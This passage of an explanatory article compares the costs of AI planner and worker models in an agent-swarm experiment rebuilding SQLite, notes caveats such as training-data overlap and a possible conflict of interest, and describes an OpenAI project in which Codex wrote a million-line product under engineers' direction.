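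By Lin's figures, the run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did both jobs cost $10,565, of which $9,373 went to the workers. That leaves 11% for planning and any other overhead, similar to the 13% in the planning tree. When Claude Opus 4.8 planned and a much cheaper model did the work, the run cost $1,339, about two-thirds of it for planning. The planner still used only a small share of the tokens, but each of its tokens cost more. The planning shares in both runs are far above the 0.4% for the music program, where the builder did much of the design.

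Using fewer tokens on planning may also raise the total cost of a run. Claude Fable 5 used far fewer tokens as a planner than Opus 4.8 did, but its workers used several times as many as Opus 4.8's workers, and the whole run cost substantially more. Each planner had only one run, so the difference could be due to chance. The two models may also have divided the work differently for reasons unrelated to how long they planned.

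SQLite isn't quite a new project either. People had already decided what the program should do and described it in detail, and because its source code is public, the models had probably seen it in training. Lin and his colleagues looked for cheating and shortcuts, but they couldn't remove that knowledge from the models. The published results also leave out GPT-5.6 Sol. Lin had wanted to use it, but its runs got out of control, and he didn't have time to adjust the instructions for it. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, SpaceX had recently bought the company behind Cursor. SpaceX's Grok 4.5 was one of the models compared, so Lin wasn't a neutral judge.

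The longest project that started without an existing version is an internal product at OpenAI. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) reports that Codex wrote all of it, including the tests, over five months, about a tenth of the time people would have needed to write the code by hand. The project began with an empty repository and grew to over a million lines. Three engineers, later seven, directed the agents. Lopopolo gives an average of 3.5 completed changes per engineer per day, which is about one every two and a quarter hours in an eight-hour day. So at least one five-month project divided into pieces of a few hours, much as Ngo expected. But engineers directed the work throughout, so the project doesn't show whether an agent could have planned it.
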